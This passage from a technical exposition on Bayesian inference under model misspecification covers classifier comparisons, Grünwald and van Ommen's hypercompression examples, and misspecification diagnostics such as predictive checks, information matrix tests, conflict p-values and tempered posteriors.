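Confidence intervals for θ are valid only if the product of the nuisance errors shrinks faster than the sampling error of θ, which falls as n^(−1/2). It is enough for each nuisance error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik, 2017) relaxes this to n^(−1/6) by making second derivatives vanish as well, which in this model is possible only if V isn't normally distributed. But the error of a nuisance model that is misspecified in the ordinary sense never shrinks to zero, so some bias can remain however much data there is.

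Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate for a high-dimensional function with no simplifying structure. When they reanalysed the MTurk data, reasonable learning methods led to qualitatively different conclusions about θ. I would therefore read orthogonality as protection against a nuisance model that is slightly wrong.

Even a huge error in the noise level doesn't change the estimate of group A's mean. The estimate is the value that makes (y − mean)/variance average zero, and that value is the same for every variance. The error does change the width of the posterior, however.

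### Modelling the inputs as well as the labels

There are two common ways to train a classifier, which predicts a label y from inputs x. A *discriminative* learner models only the label given the inputs. A *generative* learner models the inputs and label jointly, usually by modeling the inputs for each label, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label.

The discriminative learner gets the benefit of the split posterior automatically, because its likelihood is g(y | x, b) and any separate model of the inputs would drop out. The inputs can be arbitrary, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out for online classification in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. The generative learner uses its whole model of the inputs to predict, so a fault anywhere in that model can change the predicted label.

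For example, a database might hold the results of two medical tests for a condition that half of patients have. Test 1 is right 90% of the time, test 2 is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The database mistakenly records the result of test 2 twice, in separate columns. *Naive Bayes*, a simple generative method, treats all inputs as independent once the label is known. It estimates the accuracy of every column correctly, but counts test 2 as two pieces of evidence. When the tests disagree, it compares odds of 9 to 1 from test 1 with odds of 16 to 1 from test 2, so its prediction follows the less accurate test. Its accuracy is 80%, however much data it has. *Logistic regression*, its discriminative counterpart, learns to divide the weight of test 2 between the two columns and reaches 90%.

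The parameters of naive Bayes are separate here, and the learner estimates each one correctly. The error comes from combining them, so a split posterior does not protect a prediction that depends on both parts.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, proved that with unlimited data the discriminative method's error rate is no higher than its generative counterpart's. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both draw a linear boundary between the labels. A learner that minimises classification errors converges to the error rate of the best linear boundary, and naive Bayes can't do better than that. The proof covers training that minimises errors directly. Logistic regression usually minimises log loss instead, and the same argument then guarantees only that its log loss on the labels is no higher than that of naive Bayes.

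But the generative method may need far less data. Under conditions that Ng and Jordan specify, naive Bayes gets close to its final error rate with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of inputs. On 15 datasets, Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes tended to do better at first and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it, with a few exceptions, mostly on small datasets. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran their own experiments and questioned how reliable this pattern is. So a somewhat wrong model of the inputs can still be useful when labelled examples are scarce.

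Long, Servedio and Simon (2007), in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails*, prove a stronger-sounding result, but misspecification isn't the cause. Their problem has two hidden strings of n bits. A third of the examples are positive and reveal the first string, and another third are negative and reveal the second. Each remaining example names a position, and its label is positive if the strings agree there and negative if they differ. A discriminative learner that has seen both strings can label every example correctly, and 14 examples give it a better than 99% chance of having seen both, however long the strings are.

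The generative learner must build one score from positive examples alone and another from negative examples alone, then pick the label with the higher score. At a position it hasn't seen, the positive score can depend only on the first string's bit (p₀ if the bit is 0, p₁ if it is 1), and the negative score only on the second string's bit (q₀ or q₁). To be right when the bits agree, the learner needs p₀ > q₀ and p₁ > q₁, so p₀ + p₁ must be greater than q₀ + q₁. To be right when they differ, it needs p₀ < q₁ and p₁ < q₀, so p₀ + p₁ must be less than q₀ + q₁. Both can't hold, so no fixed number of examples is enough for strings of every length.

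Long and colleagues concede that the problem is somewhat contrived, and report that an earlier version of the paper, which also claimed a computational gap, had a flawed proof. A Bayesian with a joint model of both strings could solve the problem easily. The learner fails because it keeps the two classes separate. An analyst who separates the parts of a model to contain a fault risks the same kind of loss, because the separation also stops useful information from passing between them.

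### Links to look for

Before trusting one part of a model whose other parts are doubtful, an analyst can look for these links:

- Shared parameters. Write out the likelihood and look for any symbol that appears both in the suspect part and in the part of interest. If records have missing values or labels, write out the likelihood for those records too.
- Shared noise. Check whether groups with different reliability have a common variance. If they do, fit separate variances and see how much the intervals change. Where the learner also has to infer the groups, or the outcome is yes or no, check the estimates as well.
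- Dependent priors. Ask whether learning the suspect parameter exactly would change the prior for the parameter of interest. If so, compare the strength of that prior with the amount of direct data.
- Bundled hypotheses. Check that the class combines every account of the suspect part with every account of the part of interest, and that none of the combinations has prior probability zero.

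## Checking whether the posterior settles at all

The limit theorems rely on assumptions that prevent bad hypotheses from keeping high posterior weight by chance. These assumptions can fail when the class contains infinitely many very different hypotheses. Each bad hypothesis loses weight as data arrive, but another that happens to fit the data so far may replace it. If the class is misspecified, this can continue forever, so the posterior may never settle, even when the class contains everything the learner needs for its task.

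### An endless supply of lucky classifiers

Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) that a Bayesian learner can keep making avoidable errors no matter how much data it has. The learner must predict a label, 0 or 1, and has an infinite list of classifiers, c₀, c₁, c₂, …, each of which returns the value of its own feature of the example as the label.

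Suppose c₀ is wrong 20% of the time and each of the others is wrong 30% of the time. The others make all their errors on the hard examples, which make up 60% of the total and on which each independently has a 50% chance of being right.

A classifier returns a label rather than a probability, so the learner has to add a noise rate before it can use Bayes' rule. The usual conversion assumes that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example. The learner can use a uniform prior for the noise rate. Its prior for the classifiers must fall slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier in its list.

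After 1,000 examples, c₀ has made about 200 errors, and its log loss is about 722 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). About 600 of the examples were hard. The chance that a given bad classifier got all 600 right is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, but the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ classifiers probably did. That classifier has almost no loss on the data. Its low prior probability adds a penalty of about 620 bits, which still leaves it about 100 bits ahead of c₀. The posterior odds are therefore about 10³⁰ to 1 in favor of a classifier that will be wrong on 30% of new examples.

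More data doesn't help. By 2,000 examples, the lucky classifier has made many errors, but another one further down the list has made none. Each new example adds about 0.60 bits to the prior penalty on the latest lucky classifier and 0.72 bits to the loss of c₀, so the bad classifiers' lead over c₀ keeps growing.

In general, if the best classifier has error rate μ, the learner can get stuck at any error rate from μ up to just below H(μ)/2, where

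H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

The difference between the learner's error rate and that of its best classifier, μ, is largest when μ is 20%, in which case the learner's error rate can be almost 36.1%. When μ is 1%, the learner can get stuck at about 4%. Grünwald and Langford also proved that the learner's average error rate can't stay above H(μ). This limit is 72% when μ is 20%, which is worse than guessing at random, and 8.1% when μ is 1%.

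The result holds for a learner that picks the most probable classifier and for one that averages over the whole posterior. For the averaging learner, the bad classifiers must be slightly worse than coin tosses on hard examples, so that combining them doesn't help. The result also holds for a common form of *minimum description length* (MDL), a method that picks the classifier that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the classifier and the labels.

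The learner can start with any probability below 1 for c₀ and still fail to find it. The posterior would converge to c₀ if the noise were the same everywhere, as the learner assumes. In one variant, this false assumption is the only thing wrong with the model. The best possible classifier is then c₀, which is always right on easy examples and wrong on a third of the hard ones, but the learner never finds it.

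The prior does matter, however. If it fell as 1/k², it would penalize the lucky classifiers by twice as many bits, and c₀ would win in the example above. The learner could still fail if c₀ had an error rate of 1%.

The data contain enough information to find c₀. Grünwald and Langford show that a learner will approach the lowest possible error rate if it minimises the training error plus the following penalty, where m is the number of examples:

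√[(ln(1/prior) + ln m) / 2m]

If c₀ has a prior probability of one half, its total after 1,000 examples is about 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the classifier with the perfect record.

### A regression with half its points exactly on the line

The classification problem is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, each observation depends on a coin toss. If it lands heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is normal noise around zero; if it lands tails, both are exactly zero. The true curve is therefore the line y = 0.

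The learner considers polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. The best hypothesis in this class by log loss is the flat line with a variance half that of the noisy points. This pseudo-true parameter is worth learning here because it also has the lowest squared error and correctly predicts the average size of that error.

The prior favours simple curves. The probability of degree p is proportional to 1/[(p + 2)(ln(p + 2))²], which gives 56% to degree 0 and less than 0.1% to degree 50. For a given noise variance, each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance as the noise. The noise variance has an inverse gamma prior, a standard choice, with parameters 1 and 1/40. (The article prints the second parameter as 40, but Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* gives 1/40, chosen to match the true noise.)

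After 100 observations, the learner's average curve swings well away from zero. The learner does very well if it leaves out the 50 or so points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the true line.

The main experiment uses 50 separate inputs instead of powers of x. Only the first four matter:

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

The noise has variance 1/20, and on average half of the observations again have every input and y equal to zero. The learner has to decide how many inputs to include. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in an earlier and longer version of the article, report that the learner's squared error was about three times the lowest possible until it had about 100 observations. It included far too many inputs, and its errors were larger than it predicted.

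In the control run, every observation was noisy, with variance 1/40, so the average noise was the same as before. The learner made accurate predictions, chose the right number of inputs and estimated its own errors correctly. Offering it 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference. When half the points were at zero, however, the learner needed a much larger sample to recover with 100 inputs than with 50.

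Grünwald and van Ommen also tried Bayesian *ridge regression*, which always uses all 50 inputs and relies on the prior to keep the coefficients small. The learner again did badly at first and recovered very slowly. When the noise variance was fixed, the estimated coefficients were still far off with fewer than about 300 data points.

Changing the details of the setup usually didn't prevent the failure. It also occurred with uniform inputs, and *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, shows it with curves built from sines and cosines. One alternative prior worked when half of the points were at zero but failed when somewhat more were. Standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of inputs, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

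### How bad hypotheses can predict well together

A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. A mixture can predict better than any single hypothesis in it. Suppose a coin is fair and the class contains three hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The best single hypothesis is 0.7, with a KL divergence of 0.087 nats from the truth. The other two each have a divergence of 0.511 nats, but an equal mixture of them predicts heads with probability 0.5, the true value.

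In the regression experiment, the learner's predictions had a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis until about 100 observations. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because log loss also measures how many bits it takes to encode the data.

An invented example with similar proportions shows how it works. Suppose that half of the points are at (0, 0) and the rest have noise variance 0.05. The best single hypothesis is then the flat line with variance 0.025. The learner instead has a posterior spread over many wiggly curves, each with an assumed noise variance of 0.005. The curves all pass through (0, 0), since so many points are there. Elsewhere they are spread out with a variance of 0.02, and their average is 0.15 away from the true line. The expected losses on new points are:

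| Prediction | Log loss at (0, 0) | Log loss elsewhere | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| A typical single curve | −1.73 | 7.52 | 2.89 | 0.046 |
| Mixture of the curves | −1.73 | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.036 |

(Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can be greater than 1.)

Each curve is a terrible hypothesis on its own, because its small noise variance makes the noisy points almost impossible. In the mixture, disagreement between the curves makes up for this. The curves agree at x = 0, so the mixture's variance there is only 0.005. Elsewhere their spread adds 0.02, which brings the variance to 0.025. The mixture's noise therefore varies with x, as it does in the real data but not in any single hypothesis in the class. This improves the mixture's log loss by more than the misplaced average worsens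 it.

Squared error depends only on the average curve, so a more realistic variance doesn't improve it. For single hypotheses with the same noise variance, a lower log loss means a lower squared error, as it did for the straight line fitted to y = x². This doesn't hold for the mixture, whose variance changes with x. A learner that needs only low log loss, for example to compress data, can safely use the ordinary posterior in this case.

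The points at zero also help explain why the learner prefers wiggly curves. After 100 observations, about 50 points are noisy, and a polynomial of degree 50 can pass close to all of them, so the data appear to have almost no noise around the curve. Each time the learner halves the assumed variance, the loss on every point at zero falls by 0.35 nats. The flat line doesn't allow the same gain, because a small variance would greatly increase the loss on the noisy points. The control run has no points at zero to provide this gain, and a closer fit doesn't make up for the extra coefficients.

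This is probably also why the failure ended at around 100 observations in the experiment with 50 inputs. No curve can pass close to all the points when there are many more noisy points than coefficients. The failure also went away when Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the noise variance well above its pseudo-true value, which kept the learner from being so confident at zero.

### Why the usual guarantee doesn't prevent this

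A similar bound on how far a Bayesian learner's total log loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis holds for continuous parameters. Each parameter of the best hypothesis adds about ½ ln n to the bound on the expected excess, where n is the number of observations. The best hypothesis in the main experiment has six parameters, so the bound for 100 observations is about 14 nats plus a constant.

The learner can stay within that limit by settling near the best hypothesis or by using a mixture of bad hypotheses that predicts at least as well. If the observations are independent and the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the best one, the posterior can fail to settle there only if such a mixture exists. Grünwald and van Ommen call it *spurious compression* when the mixture matches the best hypothesis but doesn't beat it, which can happen even in a well-specified class.

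A large amount of hypercompression is very unlikely if the model is right. Let f be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the whole dataset, and f̄ the probability that the learner's mixture gives to it. The expected value of f̄/f is at most 1, because multiplying each ratio by f and adding over all possible datasets gives at most the sum of f̄, which is 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that f̄/f reaches e^K is therefore at most e^(−K). After about 90 observations in the regression experiment, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis, which had a chance of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own model.

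### Benign and bad misspecification

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification *bad* if some mixture of hypotheses in the class is closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis, and *benign* otherwise. Misspecification of a convex class is always benign, since the class already contains every mixture.

A regression model with normal errors isn't convex, even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. The average of two normal distributions with different means isn't normal, and it has two peaks if the means are far apart. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives the same explanation of hypercompression, that averaging can take the prediction outside a non-convex class.

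Bad misspecification makes hypercompression possible but doesn't guarantee it will last. The class with coins of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 is badly misspecified if the true coin is fair, yet the learner soon settles on 0.7, which gains an average of 0.42 nats per toss on each of the others. The learner has far more bad hypotheses to choose from in the regression and classification examples.

Adding all the mixtures to the class would make it convex, but this is rarely practical. In the regression example, the learner would have to consider every possible mixture of normal distributions at each x. Grünwald and Langford point out that in classification, the posterior might then converge to a distribution that has lower log loss than c₀ but makes more errors.

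### Measuring disagreement within the posterior

Hypercompression requires hypotheses that disagree. The *mixability gap* measures how much that disagreement matters for a given observation:

gap = (average log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior) − (log loss of their mixture)

The first term is the learner's expected loss if it predicted with one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. The gap is never negative, and is zero if all hypotheses with nonzero posterior probability give the observation the same probability.

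Measuring the gap only once can be misleading. The learner in the earlier example tosses a fair coin but considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. When the two values have equal posterior probability, their average loss is 0.837 nats and the mixture's loss is 0.693, so the gap is 0.144. But at most times the learner is almost certain of one value, so the gap is close to zero and the posterior looks as if it has settled.

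The total gap over time does reveal the problem. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.25 or 0.75, the gaps would add up to about 0.74 nats on average, however many tosses there were. With a fair coin, they add up to about 43 nats after 10,000 tosses and 440 after a million, because the learner keeps becoming uncertain again. Grünwald and van Ommen prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a learner that trusts its model should expect the total gap to grow more slowly than any power of the number of observations. Their regression model doesn't meet those conditions, because the theorem requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' likelihoods can differ.

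### Which assumptions of the theorems fail

Proofs that the posterior settles under misspecification usually require the model class to be either simple or convex. Grünwald and Langford note that their class is neither. Its infinite list of unrelated classifiers can produce any labelling of the examples seen so far, so training errors are a poor guide to future errors.

For the regression example, Grünwald and van Ommen examine a 2013 theorem by De Blasi and Walker. It requires that, for any small distance, every hypothesis in the class lie within that distance of one of a finite set of hypotheses. They argue that this condition holds with 50 or 100 inputs, which is why the learner eventually recovers, but fails when the number of inputs is unlimited. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a similar limit for MDL, which eventually finds the best of finitely many submodels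 but until then may choose arbitrarily bad ones, even with a fairly large sample.

With unlimited inputs and equal noise, the ordinary posterior converges to the truth, so the size of the class is not enough to cause the failure. In both examples here, the learner can start out nearly certain of the best hypothesis and still abandon it, so a lack of prior probability isn't the cause either. It is the cause in some well-known examples of Bayesian inconsistency in well-specified models.

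### How much the examples matter in practice

The regression result comes from simulations, which can't show what happens with unlimited inputs and data. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they haven't proved inconsistency. They infer it because recovery takes longer with more inputs and because inconsistency has been proved for the related classification problem. The violated condition is sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary, so its violation doesn't prove inconsistency either. The problem still occurs at ordinary sample sizes, and a guarantee that holds only with much more data is of little use to an analyst with 100 observations.

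The data are also contrived. Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen". When they added a little noise to the points at zero, the learner still failed, but less badly. The classification result depends on an unusual model too. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have mostly used their conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs. Decision trees, for instance, usually have a separate noise rate for each leaf, which avoids the misspecification.

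Some evidence comes from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2016 master's thesis by de Heide, who fitted curves to daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and to air pollution measurements from London. Both datasets appeared to have unequal noise. The ordinary posterior overfitted, and SafeBayes, a method that gives the data less weight, did substantially better. This supports the idea that the problem can occur outside simulations, but it doesn't show that hypercompression was the cause, since SafeBayes also beat ordinary Bayes in a simulated ridge regression where the model was correct but the prior favoured coefficients that were much too large.

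An analyst could avoid the regression failure by letting the noise variance depend on x. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that anyone who looked at their data would probably choose a better model, and that this is the right response if the aim is to understand the data. They are concerned with models that people knowingly use despite their faults, such as spam filters, because some hypothesis in the class is good enough for the task. The fault would also be harder to see with 50 inputs than with one. Grünwald and Langford add that even an analyst who knows the noise is unequal may be unable to write a prior that covers every way the noise could depend on the inputs.

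## Testing for a fault and finding where it lies

An analyst never sees the true distribution, but can look for signs that the fitted model and the data disagree. It makes sense to run tests that need only the fitted model before those that require refitting it many times.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst picks a feature of the data, such as the largest value. They draw a parameter from the posterior, simulate a dataset of the same size, compute the feature and repeat. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as large as in the real one. A p-value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely reproduces that feature.

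The result depends on which feature of the simulated and real data is compared. Suppose 100 observations have variance 4, and the learner fits a normal model with variance 1, an unknown mean and a flat prior. If the feature is the average, the simulated averages scatter evenly around the real one, so the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data. Comparing sample variances reveals the fault, because the simulated values lie around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, far below the real value of 4.

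A check on a well-chosen feature can still miss a fault, because the analyst fits and tests the model on the same data. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that the p-values tend to cluster near 1/2 even when the model is right, so only a large fault produces an extreme one. A *Rejoinder* (2008) on checking hierarchical models gives the intuition that the parameters are "overtuned to accommodate for model deficiency".

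Suppose that ten measurements should centre on zero. The squares of the first nine average 1, and the tenth measurement is 10. In a normal model with unknown variance, this outlier raises the fitted standard deviation to about 3.3, so it lies only three standard deviations from zero. With a standard vague prior on the variance, the p-value for the largest absolute value is about 0.10. If the analyst instead fits the model to the other nine measurements, the p-value for the tenth is about 0.000004, or 0.00004 after correcting for the choice of the most extreme of ten.

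*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) recommends a similar split, dividing the data once into a part for fitting and a part for checking. The alternative is to correct the ordinary p-value by simulation, but *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) says this generally requires too much computation. The holdout paper adds that the correction doesn't necessarily make the check better at finding faults.

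### Comparing two estimates of precision

White's *information matrix test* estimates V and J, the two parts of the sandwich covariance that should be equal if the model is correct, and checks whether they differ by more than chance allows. With enough data, the test rejects the normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the data have variance 4. A rejection is also evidence that the posterior has the wrong width.

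If the learner also estimates the variance, it finds 4, and V and J for the mean are both 1/4. The test then depends on its other comparisons, which for a normal model check whether the data are skewed or have unusually heavy or light tails. Some faults leave every comparison unchanged. For example, if a database records each observation twice, the estimates of V and J stay the same, but the posterior is too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

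The original information matrix test makes k(k + 1)/2 comparisons for a model with k parameters, or 1,275 for 50 parameters. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, suggest that this large number may explain why the test was unstable. In their simulations of logistic regression, versions with fewer comparisons worked better. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, derive tests that make only one or two comparisons, however large the model. But it is hard to tell from a single summary number which parameter is affected.

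A rejection can also be hard to interpret. Schumann (2026), in *The Panel Information Matrix Test*, notes that the information matrix test often rejects a model with the right type of distribution because individuals differ in ways the model leaves out. Schumann's version, for data with repeated observations of the same people, gives each person their own parameter. These parameters absorb stable differences between people, so a rejection points more clearly to a wrong distribution.

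### Comparing what two sources imply

The two scales from the earlier example, one of which reads a unit too high, show how a fault can appear only when an analyst combines data. Suppose the object weighs 10 and each scale takes 50 readings with a standard deviation of 1. In a typical run, the results are:

| Data | Estimated weight | 95% interval | Estimated noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
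| Scale A | 10.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Scale B | 11.0 | 10.7 to 11.3 | 1.0 |
| Both, with one weight and one noise level | 10.5 | 10.3 to 10.7 | 1.1 |

A normal model fits each scale's readings well. The combined model is wrong, and its interval excludes the true weight, but the only sign of this in the pooled readings is slightly more noise. A posterior predictive check of their variance passes because the noise parameter was fitted to match it. The pooled distribution is so close to normal that a test for unusual tails would need about 15,000 readings for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors.

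But the conflict is obvious once the analyst uses the labels. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) gives each source its own copy of the shared parameter and compares the two posteriors. Its *conflict p-value* is twice the smaller of two probabilities, that the first copy is above the second and that it is below. The scales' estimates differ by 1.0, and the posterior standard deviation of the difference is 0.2, so the conflict p-value is about 0.0000006.

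Presanis and colleagues apply this method to twelve sources of data on HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. Simple arithmetic on their data shows an example of a conflict. In one survey 1.4% of women had recently injected drugs, and in another 2.1% of such women had HIV. Together these imply 29 infected drug users per 100,000 women. Other sources put the total number of infected women born outside sub-Saharan Africa at about 49 per 100,000, so drug users should make up 59% of that group. The model assumes that every infected drug user has a strain called serotype B and that 12% of the other infected women do, so 64% of the whole group should have it. The study that measured this proportion directly found serotype B in 5 of 31 women, or 16%.

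The first two surveys found only 12 drug users and 10 infections, so chance may explain part of the gap. If it doesn't, the fault could be in either survey, in one of the other sources or in the assumption about serotype B. The comparison narrows the search to this group of linked numbers but can't show where in the group the fault lies.

Presanis and colleagues set up 18 such comparisons. If these were independent and every part of the model were right, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) therefore adjusts for the number of comparisons.

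Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, point out that this kind of split doesn't use statistics that could describe the nature of a conflict. They add a parameter for a specific suspected fault, such as groups that vary more than the model allows, and measure how strongly the held-out data support changing it. In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, they shifted one group's mean away from the rest, and the p-values for that group fell towards zero as the shift grew.

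### Checking predictions as the data arrive

Before each new observation, the posterior implies a prediction and an expected loss for that prediction. If the model is right, the actual loss minus the expected loss averages zero at every step. An analyst can add up these differences and check whether the total drifts further from zero than chance would explain. This avoids using data twice, because each prediction depends only on earlier observations.

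In the example with variance 4, a learner that has already found the mean expects squared errors to average about 1, but they average about 4. Over the next 20 observations, it expects them to total 20, give or take 6, but they total about 80.

The choice of loss matters as much here as the choice of feature in a posterior predictive check. In the two-bit example, a learner that has settled on hypothesis B has an expected log loss of 1.39 nats per pair, and its actual loss always equals this because B gives all four possible pairs the same probability. Log loss therefore shows no fault, although the learner has missed the copying rule completely. Counting matches would reveal the fault, because under B, matches have a probability of one half and 20 in a row have a probability of about one in a million. Log loss was also misleading in the regression with half its points on the line, because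 of hypercompression.

### A posterior that stays spread out

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a misspecification test for inverse problems where the earlier checks are hard to carry out. In these problems, a scientist infers a hidden cause, such as the structure of underground rock, from its measured effects. Simulating the physics is often slow, and measurements made close together may be too dependent to split into separate sets for fitting and checking.

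Their test compares two ways of choosing a distribution over the parameters. The ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises

(total log loss of the hypotheses, averaged over the distribution) + (KL divergence of the distribution from the prior)

A *predictively oriented posterior* minimises

(total log loss of the mixture of hypotheses) + (KL divergence of the distribution from the prior)

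The two loss terms differ by the mixability gap for each observation, so useful disagreement between hypotheses improves a distribution's score only under the second rule. If one hypothesis is true, no mixture can predict better than it in the long run, and both posteriors should concentrate on it. If the model is wrong and some mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis, the predictively oriented posterior stays spread over that mixture, however much data there is.

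In the two-bit example, the ordinary posterior converges to B. The predictively oriented posterior converges instead to a mixture with 40% on A and 60% on B, because that mixture has a loss of 1.25 nats per pair, 0.14 less than B alone. It assigns probability 0.66 to the second bit copying the first, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary posterior.

Liu and colleagues compare the two posteriors' predictions rather than the posteriors themselves, which narrow at different speeds even when the model is right. They measure the average distance between the predictions, then simulate new datasets from the model with its parameters set to the ordinary posterior's mean. They repeat the calculation on each simulated dataset to estimate how large the distance would usually be if the model were right. The test rejects the model if the distance for the real data is unusually large by comparison.

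They tried the test on three small regression problems, including a straight line fitted to data from the curve y = 5 + 3x + 2x². In each problem, the distance was far outside the usual range when the model was wrong. When they increased the number of observations in one problem from 100 to 10,000, the distances expected under a correct model shrank but the distance under the wrong model stayed about the same, so the fault became easier to detect. Multiplying or dividing the weight on the prior by up to eight did not change the conclusion in any of the three problems.

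The test loses power as the number of parameters grows. Liu and colleagues fitted sums of 5, 20 and 50 sine waves to data from sin(1/x), which oscillates too fast near zero for any of these sums to fit. With more waves, the distance moved closer to the range expected under a correct model, though the test still rejected the 50-wave model.

Liu and colleagues' main application is *seismic travel time tomography*, which uses the travel times of seismic waves to map how fast they move through each part of the ground. The data were 256 synthetic travel times between 16 sensors, and the map had 441 cells. In one version, they gave the model the wrong positions for some sensors. Running the full test would have taken too long, so they compared the two posteriors by eye, which took only twice the computation of an ordinary analysis. The posteriors were almost identical when the positions were right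 and clearly different when they were wrong. The ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors.

This is encouraging, but a visual comparison has no known rate of false alarms, and the map has far more parameters than the largest model in the formal tests. Liu and colleagues' proof that the formal test has the correct false alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it relies on assumptions they have not fully verified. The test also can't detect a fault if no mixture of hypotheses would improve the predictions. For example, if the data have variance 0.25 and the model assumes 1, the predictions are already too wide, and mixing hypotheses widens them further. Tracking squared errors would reveal that fault quickly, because they would be too small for the assumed variance.

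### Why a detected fault can be hard to find

A global test measures the combined effect of every part of the model. In the two-bit example, the two posteriors differ on both bits. The predictively oriented one is closer to the truth about the second bit, but gives the first bit a 68% chance of being 1 when the right figure is 50%. A large distance between their predictions shows that something is wrong with the model class, but not that the fault began with the first bit. In the seismic example, the posteriors differ in their maps of wave speed, but the mistake is in the sensor positions, which the maps don't include. Liu and colleagues leave locating faults to future work.

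A flexible part of the model can also hide an error in another part. Suppose the analyst suspects scale A, the accurate one, and gives it an adjustable offset while trusting scale B. A weight of 11 and an offset of −1 for scale A then fit both sets of readings perfectly. If the analyst already thought an offset of about that size was plausible, the estimated offset will not look suspicious either. But the estimated weight is wrong by one unit, twice the error of the original combined model.

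Passing a test on the part of interest is therefore only weak evidence that the conclusions drawn from it are correct. Scale A's readings pass every check of fit in this model, yet the weight inferred from them is wrong. Comparing two scales would not reveal the error if both read one unit too high, because they would agree. A small sample can also hide a real conflict. With five readings from each scale, a conflict test at the 5% level would miss the one-unit difference about two times in three, while the combined estimate would still be half a unit too high on average.

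*Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) argues that a test can have much power only if the analyst can narrow down the possible faults, and that no test can rule out every form of dependence. For example, the bits of an encrypted file pass ordinary tests of randomness, but someone with the key can predict them all.

To locate a fault, the analyst can relax the assumptions about one suspect part at a time and see which change removes the conflict. But with the two scales, allowing for an offset on either one removes it equally well, so the analyst can't tell from these readings which scale is faulty. The analyst could find out by weighing an object of known weight on both.

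## Giving the data less weight

An analyst who finds a fault but can't locate it, or can't write a better model, may still have to use the model. One cheap repair keeps the hypotheses and the prior as they are and lets the data count for less. The learner raises the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the learner never moves from the prior. In between, one hypothesis's lead over another in log-likelihood is multiplied by η. A lead of 10 nats multiplies the odds by about 22,000 under the ordinary rule, but by about 148 when η is ½.

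### What the learning rate does in a normal model

Suppose n observations with average ȳ come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ, and the model fixes the variance at σ². The prior for θ is normal with mean m and variance s². Apart from a constant, the log of the tempered posterior is

−(θ − m)²/(2s²) − η × Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/(2σ²)

This is a quadratic in θ, so the tempered posterior is also normal, with

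1/variance = 1/s² + ηn/σ²

mean = (m/s² + ηnȳ/σ²) × variance

The learning rate appears only in the combination ηn/σ². Setting η to ¼ therefore has the same effect as having a quarter as many observations with the same average, or as assuming four times the noise variance. In the earlier example, where the data have variance 4 and the model assumes 1, η = ¼ gives exactly the posterior the learner would have had with the right variance.

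Giving the data less weight is no longer equivalent to assuming a larger noise variance if the learner also has to estimate the variance. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that η and 1/σ² are interchangeable in the exponent of the likelihood but not in the factor in front of it. The learner still infers the noise level from the size of the errors, and η also widens the posterior for the mean.

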